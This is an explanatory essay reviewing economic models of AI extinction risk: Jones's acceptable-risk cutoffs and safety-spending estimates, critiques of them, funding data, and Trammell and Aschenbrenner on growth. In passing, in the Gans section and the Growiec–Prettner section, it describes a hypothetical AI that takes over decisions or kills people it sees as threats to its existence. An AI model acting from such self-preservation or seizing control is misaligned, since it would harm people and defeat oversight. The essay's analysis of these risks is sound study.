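This is because wellbeing has an upper limit when gamma is above 1. For gamma of 2, the function is 7 − 1/*c*. The average American's wellbeing today is 6, and more consumption can never raise it past 7. For gamma of 3, the limit is 6.5, so the average American already has 92% of the wellbeing that consumption could ever provide. When gamma is 1, there is no limit, and enough growth can outweigh any risk short of certain death.

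Jones's richer model lets growth and wellbeing unfold over time. Without AI, consumption grows 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows 10% a year or else jumps to infinity at once, which Jones calls a singularity. The price is a single gamble at the start, in which everyone dies with probability δ. The planner adopts the AI if δ is below a risk cutoff, the highest one-time probability of extinction at which adopting it is still worthwhile:

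$$\delta^*=1-\frac{U_{\text{without AI}}}{U_{\text{with AI}}}$$

When gamma is 2, the cutoff can be worked out by hand. The planner discounts the future by 2% a year, 1% for impatience (net of births) and 1% for mortality, so living at the utility ceiling of 7 forever is worth 7/0.02 = 350. Ordinary growth of 2% a year falls short of that by 1/0.04 = 25, which leaves 325. Growth of 10% falls short by 1/0.12, or about 8, which leaves 342. Since 325 is 95.1% of 342, the cutoff is 4.9%. Infinite consumption gives the full 350, but the cutoff rises only to 7.1%, because growth without AI already provides 93% of that value.

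| Gamma | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Jones told SIEPR that growth of 10% a year would be "just as good as a singularity". His claim is nearly right in the lower two rows but badly wrong in the top row.

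In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) puts the measured value of gamma for real people at about 1.5. At that value, Jones's formula puts the cutoff for 10% growth at about 10%, twice the cutoff for a gamma of 2. The specialists in the forecasting tournament put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 3%. A planner who treated that as a one-time gamble would adopt AI with a gamma of 2 but refuse it with a gamma of 3.

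The ceiling $\bar u$ may not be fixed. The economist Philip Trammell has argued that future inventions may let people live better than any quantity of today's goods would allow, just as an infinitely rich person in 1900 could not have bought an antibiotic. If a singularity also raised the ceiling by a tenth, from 7 to 7.7, the cutoff at a gamma of 2 would rise from 7.1% to 15.6%. Jones's result that infinite consumption is worth little therefore depends on the assumption that growth will only bring more of the kinds of goods that exist today.

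### Longer lives

Jones expected that an AI able to speed growth to 10% a year would also cure diseases, so he tried halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year. This doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200 and raises the extinction risk cutoffs for gamma of 2 and 3 to between a quarter and a third.

Jones explains that mortality and extinction are "in the same units". Utility from extra consumption soon reaches its ceiling, whereas extra years of life add up without limit. A short calculation accounts for most of the jump in acceptable risk. The chance of dying adds to the discount rate, just as an extinction hazard does. Discounting at 2% makes the whole future worth 50 years of life today, and discounting at 1.5% makes it worth about 67. Fifty is three quarters of 67, so a person would break even on a 25% chance of immediate death in return for the longer life, even without any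 growth.

This also surprised Jones, who saw willingness to accept risk rise from about 4% to 25% or more. Of the paper's findings, this is the one I would least expect a reader to reach without a model. It also changes what people have to argue about, because two people who agree about the danger and about economic growth can still reach opposite conclusions if only one of them expects AI to cure aging. The model can't address whether people could get the medicine from narrower AI systems without accepting the extinction risk.

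The size of the jump is less certain than its direction. A constant death rate of 1% implies a remaining life expectancy of 100 years at every age, but Jones's value for a year of life assumes that a 40-year-old has 40 years left. Using 40 years in both places, so that the death rate falls from 2.5% to 1.25%, raises the cutoff at gamma of 2 from 29% to 40%.

Giving more weight to the future makes the planner more cautious if AI brings no medical gain, because there is more to lose, but surprisingly less cautious if AI also halves mortality. When Jones lowers the discount rate net of births from 1% to −0.45%, with gamma at 2, the highest extinction risk the planner will accept for a singularity falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises that cutoff from 30% to 91%, and even with gamma at 3 the planner would accept a nine-in-ten chance of killing everyone.

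The figure comes from dividing one small discount rate by another. Adding mortality to −0.45% gives a total discount rate of 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it, and an endless future is worth eleven times as much at 0.05% as at 0.55%. An extinction risk of ten elevenths would therefore roughly cancel out the gain from longer lives. With −0.4% in place of −0.45% the cutoff is 84%, and with zero it is 52%. Jones had a related concern that a lower death rate in his model makes the population grow faster forever. He tried a version with a fixed number of births, a fixed lifespan and no discounting, in which doubling the lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%. Weighting the future more does make longer lives more valuable, but it is unclear by how much.

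### Six in a million

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) ask a very similar question but find a much lower acceptable risk when gamma (which they call θ) is 2. Their planner chooses between ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with no AI takeover and much faster growth under an AI that makes all important decisions. If the AI's aims are wrong, everyone dies at once. With 10% growth, 1% discounting and gamma of 1, the planner accepts a 40% risk, close to Jones's 35%. With gamma of 2, the planner accepts a risk of about six in a million, compared with 4.9% in Jones's model.

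They conclude that the planner will often prefer not to develop such an AI, that the world spends far too little on AI safety, and that only unbounded utility can overturn the baseline result. A reader of both papers might think economists disagree about AI by a factor of 8,000.

They mostly disagree about how good life is now. Growiec and Prettner set wellbeing to zero at bare subsistence and measure consumption in multiples of that level. Their results imply that consumption starts at about 47,000 times subsistence. With gamma of 2, wellbeing is then 1 − 1/47,000, or 99.998% of its ceiling, before any gains from AI. Growth can add almost nothing to that, so in their model almost no extinction risk is worth taking.

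The same assumption sets the value of a year of life. With gamma of 2, their function makes that value, measured in years of consumption, one less than starting consumption. A year of life is then worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with Jones's 6. At American incomes that is nearly 2 billion dollars. Nobody behaves as if that were true, while Jones's figure at least comes from what people pay to avoid small risks of dying. With gamma of 1, their function values a year of life at about 11 years of consumption, which is why the two papers nearly agree there.

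Setting starting consumption to 7 units in Growiec and Prettner's model makes a year of life worth 6 times annual consumption, and this change alone puts the acceptable risk at about 4% when gamma is 2. Jones's cutoff is still a little higher because he adds a 1% death rate to the discount rate, which makes the growth that would have come without AI count for less. Growiec and Prettner also leave out any medical benefit. In Jones's richer model, a medical benefit overturns the cautious result even though utility has a ceiling, so this does not require unbounded utility.

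Their paper has an odder result about AI that brings 10% growth and then certainly kills everyone on a known date. With gamma of 1 and 1% discounting, the planner prefers this to ordinary growth without AI if the date is more than 145 years away. With gamma of 2, the date has to be about 1,200 years away.

They also question whether individual risk aversion is the right input. Evolution may have made people more averse to risks that strike everyone together than to equal risks that strike them one by one, which argues for more caution. But a handful of business leaders may make the decision, and their careers suggest an unusual appetite for risk. Growiec and Prettner suggest that a gamma of 1 describes a planner who has partly given in to such pressures. That seems to me to confuse what people will do with what they ought to do, and a planner's model is only about what they ought to do.

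### What survives a change of assumptions

Tom Houlden's (2024) forum post, also titled *The AI Dilemma*, summarizes Jones's paper for non-economists and then changes some of its assumptions. In Jones's simple model, the economy stops growing when the AI stops, so the planner chooses between dangerous growth and none. Houlden lets consumption grow 2% a year outside the AI period and spreads the risk over time. With gamma just above 1, growth of 10% a year and extinction risk of 1% a year, the best period for running the AI falls from 37 years to 15, cutting the total chance of extinction from about 31% to 14%. With higher gamma, the planner no longer switches the AI on.

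For an AI that delivers 10% growth and no medical benefit, and a planner with a gamma of 2, the acceptable risk is 4% in Jones's simple model, 4.9% in his richer one, zero in Houlden's, and six in a million in Growiec and Prettner's. None of these figures should be treated as the economically acceptable level of risk. SIEPR reports that Jones calls his results neither predictive nor prescriptive.

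Several effects have the same direction in every version. Raising gamma above 1 cuts the acceptable risk steeply, and a higher value on life today also cuts it. Faster growth raises it, though only slightly once wellbeing is near its ceiling. Medical gains raise it a great deal wherever modelers include them. Discounting can raise or lower it depending on the rest of the model, as Jones's 3% and 91% figures show.

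All these cutoffs apply to a planner who must adopt AI now or never. Jones says that delay may be better when safety work can lower the risk. For example, suppose that in his richer model, with gamma of 2, the risk is 4% today but ten years of research would lower it to 1%. The 4% is below the cutoff of 4.9%, so adopting now beats never adopting, by 328 to 325 in the units used above. Waiting ten years and then adopting scores 333. A risk below the cutoff is therefore not enough reason to adopt now, which is easy to miss when comparing one's own estimate with Jones's table. Jones (2025) addresses safety spending separately in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* The cutoffs also treat a world without AI as perfectly safe, whereas in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model stagnation has its own dangers.

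### Moral choices inside the parameters

Jones's planner adds up wellbeing across people, so a world with half the population is half as good. A 10% chance of extinction is therefore exactly as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. The two are also the same to a person thinking only of her own survival, since she has a 10% chance of dying either way. Parfit would have objected that only extinction prevents all later generations, and many other people also feel that the two differ.

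Jones says all this himself. In the closing paragraph of the working paper, he writes that many people have the instinct that the risks are not symmetric, and that this could lead to "more conservative cutoffs". He states the assumption openly, which is more candid than most work on the subject and lets critics see what to challenge.

I doubt that the caveat in the paper's last paragraph is enough, because the tables don't show how much lower the cutoffs would be if extinction were worse than the deaths it involves. If extinction is *M* times as bad as the model assumes, the planner adopts AI only when the risk is below the original cutoff divided by *M*. Someone who thinks extinction is ten times as bad as the deaths it involves would lower a cutoff of 4.9% to 0.5%, and one of 29% to 2.9%. A column for *M* would have let readers apply their own moral view, and most of the dispute about extinction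 would then have appeared in the results.

A less visible choice is how the model values life at low consumption. With gamma of 2, wellbeing is 7 − 1/*c*, which falls to zero when consumption is a seventh of the American average, or about 5,700 dollars a year. Below that, wellbeing is negative, which means being alive is worse than being dead in the model. With gamma of 3, the threshold is about 11,000 dollars. Billions of people live on less than that and clearly consider their lives worth living. Jones fits the function to the average American and never applies it to the world's poor in this way. But the gamble puts everyone's life at risk, and a planner who used the function for all of humanity would count the deaths of the poorest as a gain.

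Using an average also hides disagreement about how much risk to accept. Jones points out that poorer people should be more willing to gamble, because extra consumption is worth more to them. With gamma of 2, a person with half the average American's consumption values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption. She would want the AI switched on even at a risk of 2% a year, when the average American would want it off. Jones also told SIEPR that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person. The model leaves out these conflicts by assuming a single representative person and equal sharing of the gains.

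Because the model is explicit, other people can change its moral assumptions as well as its numbers, as harsimony did for population. Jones lets AI lower the death rate but not change births, which seems arbitrary for a technology that might deliver infinite consumption. When harsimony let AI raise population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the acceptable risk rose from 30% to 52%, and a high enough growth rate would have pushed it past 100%, which is meaningless. harsimony then made extinction more than proportionally worse than smaller losses of life, using functions in which extra people add less and less value, so that losing the last million people matters more than losing one million out of 8 billion. The acceptable risk was 36% in one such version and 8% in another. harsimony also argued that explicit models generally improve debates, even about a position as strange as wanting to run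 large risks of extinction.

### Whether anyone checks

Writing the assumptions down lets other people find mistakes, but only if someone checks. Houlden's post is a rare case where we can see how long that takes. He also allowed the planner to pause before deploying AI, assuming that the yearly risk falls during the pause. With growth of 30% a year under AI, a six-month pause that cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9% usually reduced welfare, because it delayed the benefits. He then looked for the best length of pause if the yearly risk fell by 10% or 20% a year during the pause. In his table, pausing was worthwhile only if the risk fell quickly and either gamma or the discount rate was low.

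That table was wrong. Houlden published the post in April 2024 with a link to his code, and in August 2025 he added a notice saying that the code had found local rather than global optima. An optimizing program like this starts from a guess and moves to nearby values as long as they improve the result. If a short pause does harm and a long pause does good, a program that starts from no pause will stay there. The new code finds worthwhile pauses that the original table missed. He left the old table in place under the notice.

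The error mattered because many of the post's readers wanted to know whether to pause, and it made pausing look like a bad idea in cases where pausing is better under the model. It went uncorrected for almost 16 months. Houlden does not say who found it, and the only comment under the post is an automated summary. Still, he corrected the result, and he had published the code, which outsiders needed to tell a bug from a surprising finding.

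Other errors remain. Adding a constant to the utility function changes this model's results, because extinction is fixed at zero. harsimony assumed it would not, and set the starting population to 1 to simplify the version that uses the logarithm of population. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so that version values humanity at its current size no more than extinction and understates what the planner has to lose. Using the actual population of 8 billion would give a logarithm of about 23.

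Growiec and Prettner write that more patient people would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction. Their results support this when gamma is 1. But when gamma is 2 and AI brings 10% growth, the acceptable risk falls from about 9 in a million at a 5% discount rate to about 2 in a million at 0.2%, so the more patient planner accepts less risk. The claim is still in the March 2025 version, directly below the table that contradicts it.

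## Jones's estimate of what to spend on reducing AI risk

Jones's 2024 cutoffs are for a planner deciding whether to adopt AI at all. In his 2025 paper he assumes that AI is coming and asks how much of its income a society should spend on making AI safer. The paper is a good test of explicit arithmetic because it has few inputs and because Jones did not think he had an answer when he started. He writes that the question at first seemed "too open-ended to be usefully addressed by standard economics", and that the Covid pandemic showed him how to approach it.

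### From Covid to a share of income

Covid carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and Americans lost nearly 4% of GDP while trying to limit it. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the existential risk from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If AI is at least as dangerous as Covid, he argues, a comparable sacrifice could be worthwhile. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. An earlier model he built with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow implied that Americans would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether.

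The comparison is suggestive at best. The number of deaths it prevented justified the sacrifice, and the 0.3% doesn't give that number. People also had good reason to think that staying at home worked, but nobody has a similar reason to trust any particular method of making AI safe.

Jones's second method starts from the value of a statistical life. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, which is more than the annual US GDP per person of $85,000. Spread over 20 years, that is roughly 5% of GDP a year. This is the most people would pay to eliminate the risk entirely. Since nobody is offering to eliminate it, the calculation also needs an estimate of how much the spending would reduce the risk.

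In the model, a planner divides income between consumption and safety for some years, after which AI either kills everyone or doesn't. The planner raises safety spending until the next dollar buys only a dollar's worth of extra survival. Rearranged, that condition reads

$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\eta\cdot\delta\cdot V$$

where *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, δ is the probability of extinction, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones takes 0.01 for η and 1% for δ. Since $10 million is about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year, the product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

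The 180 comes from regulatory practice and the 1% is within the range of expert estimates, but Jones says only that the 0.01 "seems plausible". In his January 2025 draft, he concluded that spending at least 1.8% of GDP was "likely optimal". By March he had changed this to "could be optimal" and added a warning to the introduction that the willingness to pay must be multiplied by the effectiveness of the spending.

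### The full model and the case for spending nothing

The full model replaces the fixed elasticity with a curve. If society spends a share *s* of GDP on safety every year for *T* years, the probability of extinction is

$$\delta(s)=\delta_0\left[1-\varphi+\varphi(1-\xi)^{Ts}\right]$$

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, which Jones sets at 1%, and φ is the share of that risk that could be removed however much is spent, which he sets at a half. The parameter ξ, also a half, is the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, and the dangerous period *T* lasts ten years. With these values, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, as Jones says in his August 2025 slides.

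With a gamma of 2 and no weight on future generations, Jones estimates that optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. Jones then changes one input at a time. Halving the initial risk lowers the estimate to 8.3%, and assuming that spending can remove only a fifth of the risk lowers it to 5.9%. Valuing one future generation as large as the present one raises it to 29.5%. No variation gives an estimate below 5%.

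Jones also asks when the planner should spend nothing. Each dollar removes less risk than the one before it, so the planner can look at the first dollar alone. If it buys less than a dollar's worth of survival, no later dollar will do better. From the slope of the curve at zero spending, Jones gets this condition for spending nothing:

$$\xi T\cdot\varphi\,\delta_0V<1$$

The term φδ₀*V* is what people would pay to eliminate the removable risk. Jones lowers *V* from 180 to about 120 here because a 40-year-old will have only 30 years left when the danger arrives and because he discounts the future by 1% a year. With a 1% risk, half of it removable, φδ₀*V* is 0.6, or 60% of a year's income. Multiplying this by ξ*T*, which is 5, gives 3, so the planner spends. If the risk, the removable share or the effectiveness of spending were one-fifth as large, the product would be 0.6 and the planner would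 spend nothing.

Because the inputs multiply, two people who both put the risk at 1% can disagree completely about the budget if only one of them thinks money reduces the risk. A pessimist who believes extinction is very likely and unpreventable should spend as little as an optimist who sees no danger. Debates about the probability of doom tend to miss this. For anyone who already accepts a risk of a percent or so, the main question is whether spending can reduce it, and the condition makes that question hard to overlook.

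### A missing factor of ten

The baseline answer cannot be right, however. An average American would pay at most $100,000 to remove a 1% risk entirely, which is $10,000 a year over ten years, or about 12% of GDP per person. Yet in the full model the planner pays 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years to remove only a third of the risk.

The cause seems to be an error in units. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, but his planner chooses spending for a whole ten-year period. A life worth 120 years of consumption is worth 12 of these periods, but Jones uses 120. The planner therefore counts the safety bought by ten years of spending but the cost of only one year. Once the cost covers every year, *T* drops out of the condition for spending nothing. The baseline product is then 0.3 instead of 3. Without Jones's approximations it is 0.42, which means that the first dollar buys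 42 cents' worth of survival and the best budget is zero.

For a quicker check using Jones's slide on the baseline, spending a year's GDP lowers AI risk by a quarter of a percentage point. That reduction is worth $25,000 to someone whose life is valued at $10 million, but the spending costs $85,000 per person.

The table gives Jones's answer for each of his variations, and what the first dollar buys if the model's cost covers the whole period.

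| Change from the baseline | Jones's answer, share of GDP a year | Survival bought by the first dollar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | $0.42 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | $0.21 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | $0.85 |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk | 5.9% | $0.17 |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | $0.68 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | $0.14 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | $0.98 |
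| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | $0.21 |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2% | $0.63 |
| Dangerous period of 5 years | 16.9% | $0.52 |
| Dangerous period of 20 years | 10.2% | $0.26 |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | $1.55 |

Spending is worthwhile only in the last row, where the planner would devote about 5% of GDP to safety. Jones claims that even a purely selfish society should spend heavily, but this doesn't hold at his own baseline inputs.

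Other inputs can justify spending. A selfish planner should start spending once the initial risk passes about 2.4%, and at 5%, the lower of the two survey medians, the best budget is 8.3% of GDP. But the survey did not ask about the next ten years. The specialists in the forecasting tournament put the risk at 3% for the whole period to 2100, and only part of that would fall within a decade. The planner could also count the lives of foreigners. If American money alone had the effect that Jones assumes, it would protect 8 billion people, and valuing each non-American life at a tenth of an American one would raise the value of the first dollar spent to about $1.40.

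The slip appears in the January 2025 draft, the March working paper and the August slides, and the published comments on the paper do not mention it. The abstract of the chapter that Jones (2025) published in *The Economics of Transformative AI* still says that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most scenarios. Jones called one of his results "stunning", but two lines of arithmetic from his own introduction show that it is a mistake. Readers can do this arithmetic only because he wrote out his reasoning.

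### Ten million simulations

To allow for uncertainty about the inputs, Jones ran a Monte Carlo simulation, running the model many times with inputs drawn at random from set ranges. He drew the initial risk evenly from 0 to 2%, the removable share from 0 to 100%, the effectiveness of a year's GDP from 0 to 99%, the value of life from $5 million to $15 million and the dangerous period from 5 to 20 years. Over 10 million runs, the planner's best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When Jones raised the upper limit on initial risk to 10%, the average budget rose to 20.7% of GDP and the share of runs with a budget of zero fell to 13%.

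Jones presents these runs to illustrate that his main result is robust, and it does hold for many combinations of inputs. But the 65% depends on ranges that Jones chose, so it isn't the probability that spending is justified. The simulation draws the risk evenly from between 0 and 2%, so on average only one run in 200 has a risk below 1 in 10,000, and values near the public's answer of 1 in 30 million almost never come up. The simulation also leaves out the possibility that spending increases the risk, which could happen if safety research also helped companies build more powerful systems.

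Every run also repeats the unit error, so running the model more times would not reveal it. When every year's cost is included, about 85% of the runs end at zero.

Averaging the best budgets is also a problem, because a government has to pick one budget without knowing which run it is in. That choice depends on what the first dollar is worth on average across the runs. Over Jones's ranges, again with the full cost, it is worth 52 cents, so the government should spend nothing. The recommendation reverses if the range for the risk extends up to 10%, because the first dollar is then worth about $2.60.

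Jones has a better test in the same paper, a chart of the combinations of risk and effectiveness at which spending at least half a percent of GDP is worthwhile. This is the right kind of answer to deep uncertainty because readers can find their own beliefs on the chart without giving weight to Jones's, though it would need to be redrawn with the full cost.

### Who would pay, and for what

Judith Chevalier, an economist at Yale, discussed the paper at a National Bureau of Economic Research conference. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, says its main message seems "incontrovertible" but notes that Jones never specifies who would spend the money. A country that prevents extinction protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing, so each has a reason to wait for the others. That reason is weaker in a pandemic, where someone who stays home mostly protects herself and a government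 that pays for a vaccine can give it to its own citizens first. If rich countries slow their own AI development instead of spending, others may speed up and undo the benefit.

She also doubts that the value of a statistical life describes what societies will pay to prevent extinction, and she uses asteroid defence as a test. By her rough calculations, the United States spent less than $2 billion on finding and deflecting asteroids from 2015 to 2024 and about $300 million in 2025. She assumes a generous total of $3 billion. She guesses that the program halved a yearly risk of 2.4 in a million that an asteroid destroys the country or a substantial part of it. Over ten years, that reduces the risk by 12 in a million, which for 340 million people means about 4,000 expected lives saved, at $750,000 each. This is a tenth of the $7.5 million per life that Jones uses after adjusting for age. European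 governments spend about half as much per person as the United States, and the rest of the world spends almost nothing. Yet in a 2023 survey, 60% of Americans wanted asteroid defence to be a top priority for NASA, and only 9% thought that NASA shouldn't do it.

If a life is valued at $750,000 instead of $7.5 million, even Jones's uncorrected equation gives a baseline budget of zero. It is less clear that anybody should use the lower figure. It is based on what governments did, and people's trouble with tiny probabilities may explain that better than a considered view that lives lost to asteroids are worth little. Chevalier raises this explanation, along with the possibility that people really do see extinction as less bad than the sum of the deaths. Her estimate also counts only ten years of the program's benefits, and counting more would lower the implied value of a life further.

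Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, had discussed an earlier presentation that summer. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari (2025) praises the paper as "admirably bold" and urges economists not to abandon important problems for lack of data. But he puts two question marks over the 0.01. He also lists reasons to distrust surveys of AI researchers, including the wording of the questions and the charge that people already worried about extinction funded and designed the surveys.

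His most useful objection is that Jones's planner spends money on safety and leaves AI development alone, while most of the measures that experts propose would also slow or constrain AI. Society would then give up some growth, which the 2024 paper models, so the two models would have to be combined.

Lashkari also suggests that the planner might dislike not knowing the probabilities, which economists call ambiguity aversion. One standard way to model this is to assume the planner chooses the action that does best under the worst plausible probabilities. In Jones's model, that planner spends nothing, because Jones's ranges include a case in which the risk is 2% and no amount of money reduces it. This is the worst case at every budget. Whether ambiguity aversion favors spending therefore depends on whether the planner is more pessimistic about the size of the risk or about how much spending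 can reduce it.

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto who attended the NBER conference, took this point further on his blog. He wrote that the only known way to deal with superintelligent AI is to slow its improvement dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. He also saw AI's value as a reason for optimism. In the argument he had heard, a superintelligent AI kills people because it thinks they threaten its existence, but Gans argued that people have no reason to threaten something so valuable to them.

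Gans's optimism applies only to an AI that kills in self-defence. In Jones's paper the danger may also come from a person who uses AI to design a virus, and Gans thinks that malicious use deserves more attention. An AI might also harm people while pursuing some other aim, even if they valued the AI highly. Gans's remark about slowing down is harder to dismiss. If nothing else works and slowing down is politically impossible, spending has almost no effect and the best budget is close to zero.

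Economists have since modeled effectiveness in more detail, but they haven't measured it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller to begin with. That is a far better return than Jones assumed, but the size of the reductions depends on how Gan calibrated the effect of safety research.

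In a Stanford interview (Gilson, 2026), Jones describes the race among AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company continues because its own restraint would not stop the others. He doesn't have a worked-out policy plan, but he suggests taxing specialized AI chips to pay for safety research and making international agreements like those on nuclear weapons. He couldn't name the right amount to spend, but he said it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

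### What the world spends now

The usual estimate of current spending comes from Stephen McAleese, a software engineer who added up grants in public databases. DT Next's *Future-proofing* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article, gives his total for 2024 as a little over $100 million worldwide, about 0.03% of the $300 billion that 1% of American GDP would amount to. A forum post by Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, concluded that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much. ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.)

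Those ratios are already out of date. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists what the main philanthropic funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026, which adds up to roughly $540 million and $1.8 billion respectively. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for more than half of each total. Many entries are best guesses, a few grants are counted twice because one funder gives through another, and one funder's 2026 figure is double its figure for the first half of the year. The increase over McAleese's figure may also partly reflect a wider definition of AI safety.

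Both tallies leave out most of what companies and governments spend. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field, found that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, so the true total could be several times larger. Even ten times the philanthropic figure for 2026 would be $18 billion, about 6% of the $310 billion that makes up 1% of American GDP. Investment in AI infrastructure and models, by contrast, is expected to reach about $769 billion this year, according to McKinsey figures in The Tribune's *AI infrastructure investment seen surging to USD 769 bn in 2026* (2026).

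The size of the gap depends on whether 1% of GDP is the right target, but one can argue for more spending without setting a target. Philanthropic spending is about 0.006% of American GDP, so on Jones's curve the next dollar is worth practically the same as the first. The next dollar is worth 42 cents to a selfish country facing a 1% risk and a little over $2 to one facing a 5% risk.

Spending that passes this test might still do less good than spending the same money elsewhere. A commenter under Impatient_Longtermist's post noted that some charities in poor countries save a life for about $5,000, roughly 1/2,000 of the $10 million in Jones's calculation. Impatient_Longtermist agreed, but replied that Jones was addressing policymakers in the terms that governments use for their own citizens.

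## Trammell and Aschenbrenner on whether faster growth is safer

Jones's planner can refuse AI and live safely without it. But nuclear weapons and the means to engineer pathogens already exist, and they would stay dangerous even if all research stopped. Philip Trammell, then at Oxford, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, start from this fact in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They conclude from their model that speeding up technology can lower the chance that humanity ever destroys itself, even if it makes the next few decades more dangerous. The result surprised many people who worry about extinction and want to slow technology down for the sake of the far future.

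### Counting risk by technology level

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the term state risk for a yearly hazard that depends only on society's current level of technology, so danger accumulates with the time spent at each level. Suppose humanity spends 20 years at a level with a hazard of 1% a year, then 10 years at a level with 2% a year, and then reaches a level that is safe forever. Its chance of surviving is 0.99^20 × 0.98^10, or about 67%.

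If technology advances twice as fast, the two dangerous periods last 10 years and 5 years, and the chance of surviving rises to 82%. The annual risk at each level is the same as before, but humanity spends half as long there. If technology stops at the first level forever, the 1% annual risk never ends and the chance of long-run survival is zero.

The general argument needs one change of variable. Let *A* be the level of technology, δ(*A*) the hazard at that level, and $\dot A$ the speed at which *A* rises. Cumulative risk *X* is the sum of the hazard over all future time, and the chance of surviving forever is $e^{-X}$. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the sum in two ways:

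$$X=\int_0^\infty \delta(A_t)\,dt=\int_{A_0}^{\infty}\frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA$$

The left side adds up the hazard year by year, and the right side adds it up level by level, multiplying each level's hazard by the time spent there (1 divided by the speed). As long as technology keeps advancing, society passes through every level exactly once, so higher speed can only shrink the terms. In the example, *X* is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, and doubling the speed halves it.

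If the hazard summed over all time is infinite, catastrophe is certain eventually, and a temporary acceleration doesn't change that. If the sum is finite, an acceleration lowers it, so faster progress never reduces the chance of long-run survival. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the reverse case with a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard might be much lower there, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialization again. If the century were replayed enough times, one replay would presumably end in catastrophe.

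The formula also gives the size of the gain, which is one year's worth of the current hazard for each year at double speed. If today's hazard is 0.1%, that is a tenth of a percentage point, however high the hazard rises later. A commenter under the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspected that the argument breaks down if humanity is now at low risk and advanced AI will bring a very high peak. Under state risk, faster growth would still reduce total risk in that case, but only slightly, while lowering the peak could reduce it a great deal.

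The results so far concern long-run survival. Over 15 years, stopping at the first level gives an 86% chance of survival, compared with 82% at double speed. Stopping falls behind after about 20 years. In slides for a January 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) noted that concern for the short term can therefore be a reason to slow down.

The average time until catastrophe can matter too. If the second level in the example never gave way to a safe one, humanity would last about 59 years on average, 55 at double speed, and 100 if it stopped at the first level. Long-run survival is zero in all three cases, so they score the same under the formula. Benjamin Todd asked about this in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), the Effective Altruism Forum thread where Aschenbrenner posted his first draft. Aschenbrenner answered that worlds in which humanity survives for a very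 long time are so much more valuable that they dominate the comparison. That is a moral judgment, and anyone who mainly cares about people alive now has reason to reject it.

### Why risk might fall as people grow richer

The argument gives no reason to expect the hazard to eventually reach a safe level. If new technology has raised the hazard for a century, we need some reason to think the trend will reverse, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner look for one in economics.

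In their second model, society could consume *A* but chooses to consume only a fraction *x* of it. It gives up the rest for safety, either by banning dangerous products or by paying for things like pandemic detection. The hazard is

$$\delta=\bar\delta A^{\alpha}x^{\beta}$$

so it rises with technology if *x* stays fixed, and falls when society sacrifices more. The planner has the same kind of preferences as Jones's, so life gains value relative to consumption as people grow richer. At first the planner gives up nothing and the hazard climbs. Later the planner starts giving up consumption and the hazard falls. Economists call such a rise and fall a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed one for inequality. Nancy Stokey had already derived one for pollution.

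Whether risk falls fast enough for humanity to have any chance of lasting depends on gamma, the same parameter that determines how much risk the planner accepts in Jones's model. If gamma is above 1, the hazard eventually shrinks by a roughly constant percentage each year, and the total risk is finite. If gamma is exactly 1, the hazard shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, and the total is infinite because the sum of 1/*t* over all future years is infinite. If gamma is below 1, the hazard settles at a level above zero. The threshold is the same at any discount rate, so the planner need not care about distant generations.

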